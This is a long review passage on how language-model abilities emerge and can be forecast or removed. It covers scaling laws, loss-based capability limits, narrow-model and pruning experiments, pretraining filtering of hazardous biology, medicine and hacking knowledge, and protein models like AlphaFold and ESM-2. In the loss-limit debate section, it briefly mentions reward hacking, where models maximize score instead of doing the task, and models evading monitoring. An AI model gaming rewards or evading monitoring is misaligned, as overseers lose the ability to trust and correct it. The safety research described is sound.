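In the run plotted in detail, the probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. The metric objection cannot account for this jump, because probability is a continuous measure and the answer is a single token, so errors do not multiply across tokens.

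Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention. Before it, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one attended to the preceding token and another copied from the matching place earlier in the prompt, much like the pair behind an induction head. To test whether this caused the improvement, they applied the attention patterns from just after the jump to the copy of the model from just before it, without changing its weights. Applying these patterns to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. They found similar behaviour in three other tasks, including one where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

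To study the cause more cleanly, they trained a small network on artificial data. The inputs were strings of 16 random bits, and each bit of the answer depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped, each time because the network had found the right inputs for another bit of the answer. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once, so the hard part had been finding those inputs.

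All of this concerns small models and narrow tasks, most of which consist of a single prompt. A broad exam averages over many skills that may arrive at different times, so its score could rise smoothly even if the score on each skill jumped. The random-start results let a developer estimate what proportion of models of a given size will learn a skill, but this helps less when the developer can afford to train its largest model only once.

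### Extending the curve to larger models

Developers try to forecast the performance of large models with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller models. These formulas predict pretraining loss over a very wide range, but the evidence on whether they predict test scores is mixed. Two papers published five months apart in 2025 seem at first to contradict each other on this.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, July 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Only 18 (39%) followed the simple curve assumed in forecasting scores from loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, alternately rose and fell, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

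The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Two models trained on different text can only be compared on a third collection. Lourie and colleagues found that, for a test of answering questions about a passage, switching this collection from web pages to computer code reversed which training data looked better. Small changes in a test also had large effects. CommonsenseQA gave a clean curve in one study but an up-and-down one in another, which used a different number of answer options and had other differences in set-up.

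In December, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reported much better results. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and skipped the step of predicting loss first. Their formula goes directly from training computation C to accuracy Q:

−log Q = A / C^α

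Here A and α are constants they fit for each test, and on multiple-choice tests they rescale Q so that guessing counts as zero. If α is about 0.3, a tenfold increase in computation halves −log Q. Successive tenfold increases would then raise an accuracy of 9% to 30%, 55%, 74% and 86%. Accuracy rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off, although the same formula applies throughout.

Krajewski's team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across twelve tests, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K.

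The two findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues kept their own training recipe constant and chose twelve popular tests, while Lourie and colleagues took a larger and more varied set of tasks as they found it. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were noisy. That is a sensible way to fit a curve, but it excludes the scores near chance that Wei and colleagues were writing about. The result shows that developers can predict further improvement in a skill that has already begun to rise, but not that they can predict when a skill still at chance will begin to rise.

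Another method, *model ladders*, first predicts a model's loss on the test answers and then converts that loss into accuracy. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) reports results between the two extremes. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the method's predictions were within 2 points of the actual accuracy on four of eight tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Scores on those other four also varied a good deal from one saved copy of a model to the next, which limits how accurately any method could predict them.

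OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated much further, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it used the average logarithm of the pass rate on a set of programming problems. Taking the logarithm turns p⁵ into 5 log p, which removes the apparent jump in the five-digit example. The metric objection therefore helps forecasters choose what to extrapolate.

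### Pretraining loss as a general yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using loss to track general progress without choosing a test for each skill. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models on its internal code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI had kept this code out of training for this purpose. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for that model.

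These figures are not comparable with Du's threshold of 2.2. Code is more predictable than most writing, and loss per token depends on how a tokenizer divides the text. If one tokenizer splits a page into twice as many tokens as another, a model using it will have half the loss per token, even if both models predict the page equally well. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model's loss of 0.819 directly with OpenAI's results only because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and test data.

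Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. OpenAI accepts this in its proposal, under which developers would agree on limits to the loss of their models and would not pass a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

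The figures also show that loss can depart from its trend. OpenAI points to a steep acceleration in 2026, which it attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and computation, and to a lesser extent to automation. A scaling law describes the effect of using more computation with a given training method, so it is little help in predicting a better method. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

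Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese news site IT之家 published Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

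| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. According to IT之家, Kaplan adds that developers could game a limit on loss. He says the limit might also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring.

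OpenAI had already conceded the main factual point, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. The disagreement is mostly about how much weight a limit should put on loss. For forecasting, Kaplan's figures mean that even a reliable link between loss and ability, such as the one Du and colleagues found, would cover only what a model has learned by the end of pretraining. Later stages add skills that developers train for deliberately.

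### Unforecast skills and untargeted skills

Whether anyone forecast a skill is a separate question from whether anyone targeted it. Wei's list of emergent abilities includes some that researchers trained for. For example, Google researchers fine-tuned models on tasks phrased as instructions so that the models would follow new ones. This made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Instruction following therefore met the narrow definition of emergence even though researchers had targeted it, but other researchers soon induced it in smaller models of a different design.

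Developers can also expect a skill without choosing data for it, as GPT-3's makers did with learning from examples in a prompt. The Apple team targeted mathematics, drawing a tenth of the training text from a collection of mathematical reasoning, and its forecasts for that skill were fairly accurate. A skill can also become a target later. OpenAI says GPT-4 was already good at working through a problem in steps, which prompted its researchers to train later models for that ability.

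The evidence from BIG-Bench onwards suggests that developers can often predict the score on a test they have already chosen, once the score has begun to rise and if they keep the training method constant. They are much worse at predicting when performance on a task will first rise above chance.

A graph of scores against model size gives little evidence about whether developers targeted an ability, because it cannot establish what was in the training text or why it was there. Wei and colleagues do remark that few-shot tasks are "not explicitly included in pre-training", but their graphs cannot confirm this. To settle the question, researchers need a record of the data and rewards, or an experiment that removes some of the data, as Briakou and colleagues did for translation.

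## Experiments in making a model narrow

Removing training data can show where a skill came from and whether a model needs broad training to be good at it. The best programming models can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, which a company that only wants a coding assistant doesn't need. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked when developers can build a model with only the skill they want. They tried both training a network on one task from the start and cutting down a broad network. Other researchers have left a single subject out of a general model's training and measured what else the model lost.

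### Parity and the composite task

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Changing any bit changes the parity, so someone who sees only three of the four bits can only guess. A network that has found only some of the relevant bits predicts parity no better than one that has found none. This is why the loss on parity tasks tends to stay level and then drop suddenly, as it did for Baherwani and colleagues' small network.

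Michaud and colleagues gave their networks several parity tasks at once. Each input has some task bits, which are random, and some control bits, which show the network which task to do. Suppose control bit A means "give the parity of the first two task bits" and control bit B means "give the parity of the last two". If the task bits are 1011, the answers are:

| Control bits switched on | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Correct answer |
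|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 1011 | 3 | 1 |

The input does not show which task bits belong to which control bit, so the network has to learn this from examples. The task in the last row is a composite of the other two. A network can solve it by counting the ones across all four bits, or by finding the parity of the answers for A and B (1 and 0).

An earlier version of the problem switched on only one control bit at a time. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) used it to study when skills appear. A network was given five parity skills, some much more common in the data than others. Each skill appeared abruptly, with the most common first. In the paper's mathematical model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. After one constant was fitted to the first skill,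 the model predicted when the network would learn the other four. This is a rare successful forecast of skills that had not begun to appear, but it relies on knowing all the skills in advance and on the skills being independent. The composite task drops the assumption of independence.

### Why the simpler tasks helped

The main experiment used 64 task bits and four simple tasks, each with its own four relevant bits. The composite task was to find the parity of all 16 relevant bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, each from a different random start, on an equal mixture of the five tasks, so the composite task made up a fifth of the examples. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the composite task, most of them within about 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples.

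The likely reason is that finding 16 relevant bits at once is extremely hard. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network does not try the choices one by one, but these numbers give some idea of the difference in difficulty. When trained on the mixture, a network can first learn the four simple parities, and the composite task then only requires the parity of four values it already computes.

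If this explanation is right, a second hidden layer should help, because the network can compute the four parities in one layer and combine them in the next. The second layer did help, since only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer of the same width learned the composite task, and those took longer. Widening the single layer until the network had as many weights as the two-layer version did not help (16 of 40). But networks with one hidden layer still learned faster from the mixture than from the composite task alone, even though they had no later hidden layer in which to combine the parities. Michaud and colleagues note this but do not explain it.

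They also warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that nobody knows how common such strong effects are in real problems. In many fields, developers do train good specialised models using only data from that field. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to learn from a large collection of text.

The experiment's data was also narrower than the phrase "broad data" suggests, because the four additional tasks were parts of the composite task. Someone who knew this could include them deliberately and still have a purpose-built system. The experiment therefore shows that learning a skill may require training on its prerequisites, but leaves open whether unrelated material helps, such as Roman history for programming. However, nobody has a full list of the prerequisites for a skill like programming, and training on almost everything is one way to include them without knowing what they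 are.

### Cutting a broad network down

If a skill needs broad training, developers could train a general model first and then remove the abilities they don't want. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network, usually followed by a little more training to recover lost performance. In selective pruning, researchers estimate how much deleting each part would change the loss on the wanted task, then delete the parts with the smallest effect.

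Michaud and colleagues first tried narrowing small networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks. They deleted as many units as they could while still able to restore 98% accuracy on one family with some retraining. In some networks, this destroyed the ability to do the other family. In others, a little training partly restored that ability, because the two families had shared units. The result depended heavily on the network's random initialization.

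They got a cleaner separation by training the networks further on the wanted task, with a penalty added to the loss:

loss on the wanted task + λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of each unit)

The sum runs over all the units, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With this penalty, a unit that contributes little to the wanted task tends to shrink to nothing as a whole. The researchers could then delete more units, and the unwanted skills did not return at any level of pruning.

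They next turned to language models, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. They compared three ways of making a small Python model:

- pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and retraining it on Python
- training a new small model on Python from scratch
- distillation, in which a new small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next token (here the larger model was Llama-3.1-8B)

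Distillation provides more information per token than ordinary text. After "for i in", a file contains only one continuation, while the larger model might assign 70% probability to "range" and 10% to "enumerate". Even so, pruning needed much less data than either of the other methods to produce a model of a given size and loss. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

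The comparison leaves out the text that Meta used to train Llama. That is reasonable for a developer who can download the model, but it means that the most efficient way to make a narrow model started with a broad one. The researchers measured only how well the pruned models predicted Python, not whether they had lost their other skills, so the models were smaller but may not have been much narrower.

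Their most surprising result came from deleting parts at random. This did more damage at first than selective pruning, but retraining removed nearly all of the difference. In one comparison, they deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. When the selectively pruned model had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

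Choosing carefully which neurons to keep made no lasting difference, which suggests that Llama's knowledge of Python is spread across much of the network and that each part contributes to many skills. But there are other possible explanations. Retraining on Python may have rebuilt whatever the deletions destroyed. The selection method also worked poorly for the channels between layers. When the researchers compared their estimates with the measured effect of deleting each part, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for channels, so "selective" pruning of channels was already close to random.

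### Many circuits or one procedure

Michaud and colleagues end with two possible explanations for why today's models are so general. The first is that a model has learned a large and varied collection of circuits, each of which handles a particular kind of task. If so, developers should in principle be able to transfer the circuits for one job into a small model that does that job just as well. The pruning results suggest this would be difficult, because the circuits overlap, but they don't rule it out.

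On the other account, the model's intelligence comes from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. A narrow model would then need the whole algorithm to be as strong as the general one. Developers could withhold facts about other subjects, but they would find it hard to remove the ability to reason about those subjects without weakening the skill they wanted.

Real models may combine the two. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied are identifiable circuits, but they continue repeated patterns in any kind of text, so they would be useful in both a Python model and a translation model. By contrast, the name of a Python function is useful for little except Python. If models consist of shared procedures and many subject-specific facts, a subject that depends mainly on facts should be easier to remove than one that depends mainly on general procedures.

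Where a model stores a skill also depends on how developers train the model. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a network to keep a skill in one place. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does, called GRAM. It adds a small module to each layer for every subject the developer may later want to remove. When the training text is about one of these subjects, such as the programming language Lisp, the Lisp modules are active, and training always updates them but updates the rest of the network only part of the time. Afterwards, the developer can remove most of the model's skill in Lisp by switching off the Lisp modules.

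Roland and colleagues did this for Lisp and three sensitive technical fields in an 800-million-parameter model. Switching off a module worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject's data, and performance on the other subjects fell only slightly. In further tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM still matched the results of leaving the data out. This shows that developers can place a skill in a specific part of a model while its core remains general, provided they choose the skill before training and can label the text that teaches it.

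Roland and colleagues also tested the method on children's stories to see how much a model learns about a topic it was never trained on. They compared each model with an ordinary one trained on every topic, and measured how far through its training the ordinary model reached the same loss. On stories about deadlines, a model trained without any such stories had the same loss as the ordinary model 65% of the way through training, so it had learned most of what it needed from stories on other topics.

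### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The simplest way to make a model worse at a subject is filtering, which removes text about that subject from the training data before pretraining. The resulting model is still general-purpose apart from that gap, so filtering tests one part of the case for narrow AI, which is whether developers can separate abilities from one another.

In the largest openly documented experiment of this kind, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to know little about the parts of biology most open to misuse. They flagged every document with two or more matches to a list of terms. Their stricter filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage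 of training to review the flagged documents and restored nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

They measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which a model has to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They scored above chance on the multiple-choice version, but well below the unfiltered model.

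The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on everything else the researchers tested, including general knowledge outside biology, everyday physical reasoning and following a passage. At this model size, the researchers could remove knowledge of this subject without noticeable damage to unrelated abilities. However, the models were weak for their time. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology test, and their question-answering tests did not measure performance on long practical tasks.

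The gap closed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another language model, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well with the summary in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still read a passage and use it, an ability they had learned from the remaining text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could therefore filter its model and give only trusted users access to a database on the sensitive subject.

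This problem is more serious for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and supply it with documents or train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training could restore the filtered knowledge, but that this took much more training than undoing the safeguards developers add after pretraining. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) writes that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, which he considers insufficient by itself for open-weight models. In 2025 he had assumed that a model with a search tool would add little to what a person could find with the same tool. He now thinks this was a mistake, because he knows how to program and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments.

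Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with a bad request doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

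Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not fall significantly. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

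Chen and colleagues also found that the unwanted subject is hard to define well. They added a second check, in which a large model judged documents against written instructions. This check had been the best at sorting artificial examples, but adding it on real training data slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous material.

Outsiders can learn little about how companies filter the training data for their commercial models. OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biology from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, in a document quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that such companies could easily do this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

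### Medicine without biology

Several later experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Medicine is well suited to testing whether one subject can be separated from another, because it overlaps with biology and researchers can check whether a model loses its medical knowledge but keeps its knowledge of biology.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Alec Radford was also first author on the GPT-2 paper, and the new paper cites the French that GPT-2 learned from phrases inside English pages. Token-level filtering can catch such phrases. For example, it can blank out a passing remark about food poisoning and keep the rest of an article on indoor farming.

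Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. One filtered model incorrectly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly below normal in biology, but its scores in other sciences and the humanities did not drop.

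Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at medicine. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that adjusted the weights to make medical text harder to predict. The table gives results for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters. Each number is the increase in loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with a model trained on unfiltered text, so a higher number means more damage.

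| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Token filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 |

Every method harmed biology more than general subjects, as one would expect if biology and medicine share some content. Suppression hurt medicine the most, yet it harmed biology less than token filtering did. But in the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, suppression was much less selective and raised the biology loss by 1.01. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model must develop separate representations of the two subjects before training can damage one and spare the other, and that larger models may reach this point earlier in training. Suppression also made medicine harder to relearn, with the largest model needing about 20 times as much medical text as one trained with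 filtering alone.

So far, filtering has had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion parameters. This trend runs against an objection that readers of O'Brien's summary raised in 2025, that a more capable model could work out the missing knowledge from what it does know.

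The pattern also appears outside ordinary language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the filtered ones were trained without viral proteins. On one prediction task, the filtered models gained 99% as much from the increase in size as unfiltered ones did when tested on other proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins, so the gap on viral proteins widened. The filtered models' gain on viral proteins was still sizeable, and it must have come by transfer, since those proteins were absent from their training data. Reversing the filter's effect by further training on the missing proteins took little compute, even for the largest model.

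These trends are weak evidence about the most capable models. Much of medicine consists of facts that nobody could deduce from first principles, such as which drug doctors give for a given disease. The experiments also tested models too small to do much reasoning. A model that can reason for hours, run programs and search the web has other ways to make up for missing knowledge.

### Removing hacking from a programming model

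In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the 3-trillion-parameter class. It wanted to reduce the model's ability to attack computer systems while keeping its general programming ability. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot had found that material on security flaws had got into both the later pretraining text and the reinforcement learning tasks. By this account, the hacking ability began as a by-product of developing a model for breadth. Anthropic has also tried to reduce one skill in a released model.

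Moonshot removed the material from both stages. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar model without these measures. The filtered model still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

This loss is much smaller than in the medical experiments. The filter may have missed some of the relevant text, but the kind of skill involved probably also matters. A model that has read nothing about a disease lacks facts it can't easily replace. Finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding what the program does, which a model also needs to write and repair code. Removing lessons about attacks leaves that understanding in place, and Moonshot could not have removed it without giving up the programming ability it wanted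 to keep.

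## AlphaFold and protein language models

Researchers have worked on predicting a protein's shape both with a system designed for the task and with models trained only to predict sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Most chains fold into a specific three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape can take months or years of laboratory work. By 2021 they had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins and knew billions of sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

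### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, designed AlphaFold 2 specifically to predict protein structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes how it works. Before the network runs, ordinary programs search databases for related proteins and line up their sequences, position by position, in a multiple sequence alignment. If any relatives have known structures, the network can use a few of those too.

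The alignment contains clues about shape because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 sits against a negatively charged one at position 80. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 12, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the charge at position 80. Two positions that vary together across hundreds of relatives are therefore probably close together in the folded protein. Biologists already used this idea to predict structures, but their predictions were usually far less accurate than laboratory measurements unless someone had solved the structure of a close relative.

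Jumper and colleagues designed the network around the geometry of the problem. Its first part works on the alignment and on a second table, which has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. The distances between any three positions have to be consistent. If positions 12 and 80 are 6 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and positions 80 and 150 are also 6 ångströms apart, then positions 12 and 150 can be at most 12 ångströms apart. The network therefore updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles that include that pair. This makes the rule about distances easier to learn, but doesn't enforce it.

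The network's second part turns these tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can move and rotate freely, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves them into place over several steps. Rotating the whole protein does not change the calculation, so the network does not have to learn from examples that a rotated protein has the same shape. The loss aligns the predicted and true structures on each piece in turn and measures how far the atoms are from their correct positions.

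Jumper and colleagues trained their network on protein structures released by April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory measurements. They then used the trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the highest-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on these predictions and the original structures. As a side task, they hid some of the amino acids in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in.

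DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14 in 2020, the fourteenth round of a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. Across all atoms, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. *Where to From Here?* reports that AlphaFold 2's predictions for about 70% of the targets were as accurate as experiments. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes.

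In Stoica and colleagues' terms, AlphaFold 2 was fully specified, because the task was clear and anyone with a measured structure could check the answer. Its developers wanted one skill and chose the data, loss and architecture for it. The network also learned things that nobody had built in. Its predicted structures have correct hydrogen bonds, although its designers gave it no formula for scoring them. For one CASP14 protein, it correctly placed the amino acids around a zinc ion, although it does not predict the ion itself.

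### Structure learned by filling in blanks

The ESM (Evolutionary Scale Modeling) models, which began at Meta, are trained only to fill in hidden amino acids, a side task in AlphaFold 2's training. Rives and colleagues trained an early version on 250 million protein sequences. The review *Generative models for protein sequence modeling* describes how they could then use its internal representations to recognise distantly related proteins and predict which parts of a protein touch.

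In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (2023), Lin, Akin and colleagues trained a later version, ESM-2, in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. They hid 15% of the amino acids in each sequence and trained the model to predict them from the rest. The loss has the same form as for text but counts only the hidden positions. Neither the loss nor the training data includes any protein structures. A model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids would have a perplexity of 20. The smallest ESM-2 model had a perplexity of 10.45 and the largest 6.37.

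If positions 12 and 80 touch, the amino acid at position 12 helps predict a hidden one at position 80. Training therefore favours attention heads that carry information between positions in contact. To predict whether two positions touch, researchers take a weighted sum of the strength of each head's attention between them. They choose the weights using some proteins with known structures, but leave the language model unchanged. Lin and colleagues count two amino acids as touching if they are within 8 ångströms of each other.

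Most of the structural information is already in ESM-2 before the sum is fitted. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues tested the model without fitting anything to structures in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024). They changed each amino acid in a sequence to every possible alternative and recorded how the model's predictions changed at all the other positions. A strong effect of position 12 on position 80 suggests that the two touch. Of the long-range pairs this method ranked highest, 80% were real contacts, compared with 87% for the fitted sum and 67% for a standard statistical analysis of alignments. However, all 1,431 proteins in this test had more than 1,000 known relatives, which makes their contacts easier to learn.

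Larger ESM-2 models contained more structural information. Lin and colleagues trained a small module to turn each model's internal representations into atom positions, and scored the results with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the overall fold is right. On 194 recently solved structures from CAMEO, a continuing assessment of prediction methods, the largest model scored 0.72, 14% better than the model with 150 million parameters. On 51 harder proteins from CASP14, it scored 0.55, a gain of 17%. Across all the model sizes, average scores rose as perplexity fell, with a correlation of about −0.99.

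Individual proteins improved less evenly. The table shows two examples that Lin and colleagues chose, with the error in ångströms and the model's perplexity on each sequence.

| Parameters | 7QQA, error | 7QQA, perplexity | T1056, error | T1056, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 7.7 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| 35 million | 7.0 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| 150 million | 3.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
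| 650 million | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 billion | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 15 billion | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about metrics doesn't easily explain these jumps, because a distance in ångströms is a continuous measure. Perplexity fell sharply at the same steps, so the larger model was also much better at predicting the sequence.

The structural information in ESM-2 is a by-product by the definition used for GPT-2's French, since nothing in the data or the loss refers to protein structure. Lin and colleagues still expected this information to develop as the models grew, because structure causes many of the patterns in the sequences, and they trained the series partly to study this. They did not predict which proteins would improve at which size.

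### Adding a structure predictor

To get accurate full structures from ESM-2, rather than only contact maps, Lin and colleagues added a large "folding head" to the 3-billion-parameter version and called the combined system ESMFold. They trained the head on about 325,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank and about 12 million predicted by AlphaFold 2, the system ESMFold was competing with. The head also had a structure module like AlphaFold's and used the same losses, so ESMFold is partly a purpose-built system.

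ESMFold takes a single sequence as input and does not search for related sequences. It scored 0.83 on the CAMEO proteins, compared with 0.88 for AlphaFold 2, and 0.68 on the CASP14 proteins, compared with 0.85. It did nearly as well as AlphaFold 2 on the 18 CASP14 proteins whose sequences its language model predicted best. When the researchers gave AlphaFold 2 only a single sequence, it did far worse than ESMFold, though its developers had not trained it to work that way.

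ESMFold's main advantage is speed. For a protein of 384 amino acids, it took 14.2 seconds on one graphics processor, about a sixth of the time AlphaFold 2's network needed. For short proteins, it was up to 60 times faster. It also avoids the search for related proteins, which can take more than ten minutes, although faster and less sensitive searches take under a minute. Lin and colleagues used this speed to predict more than 617 million structures from DNA collected in environments such as soil and seawater. The work took two weeks on about 2,000 processors, and they rated about 225 million predictions as high-confidence.

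ESMFold's developers also removed parts of a smaller version to see how much each contributed. On a measure of local accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the complete system scored 0.74. It scored 0.58 without the language model and 0.66 without most of the folding head. Leaving AlphaFold 2's predictions out of the training data lowered the score by no more than 0.04. The language model thus contributed a lot, but the system also needed a part trained specifically on structures.

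### Stored patterns or the physics of folding

Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2, which predicts a protein's shape from a single sequence, has mostly stored statistics about short stretches of sequence that tend to occur together, rather than learned the physics of folding. Its accuracy depends heavily on how many of the protein's relatives were in the training data. This would not matter if the model had learned how folding works, because a real protein's folding does not depend on its relatives. On this account, AlphaFold 2 uses evolutionary evidence from an alignment each time it makes a prediction, while ESM-2 has already stored much of that evidence in its weights.

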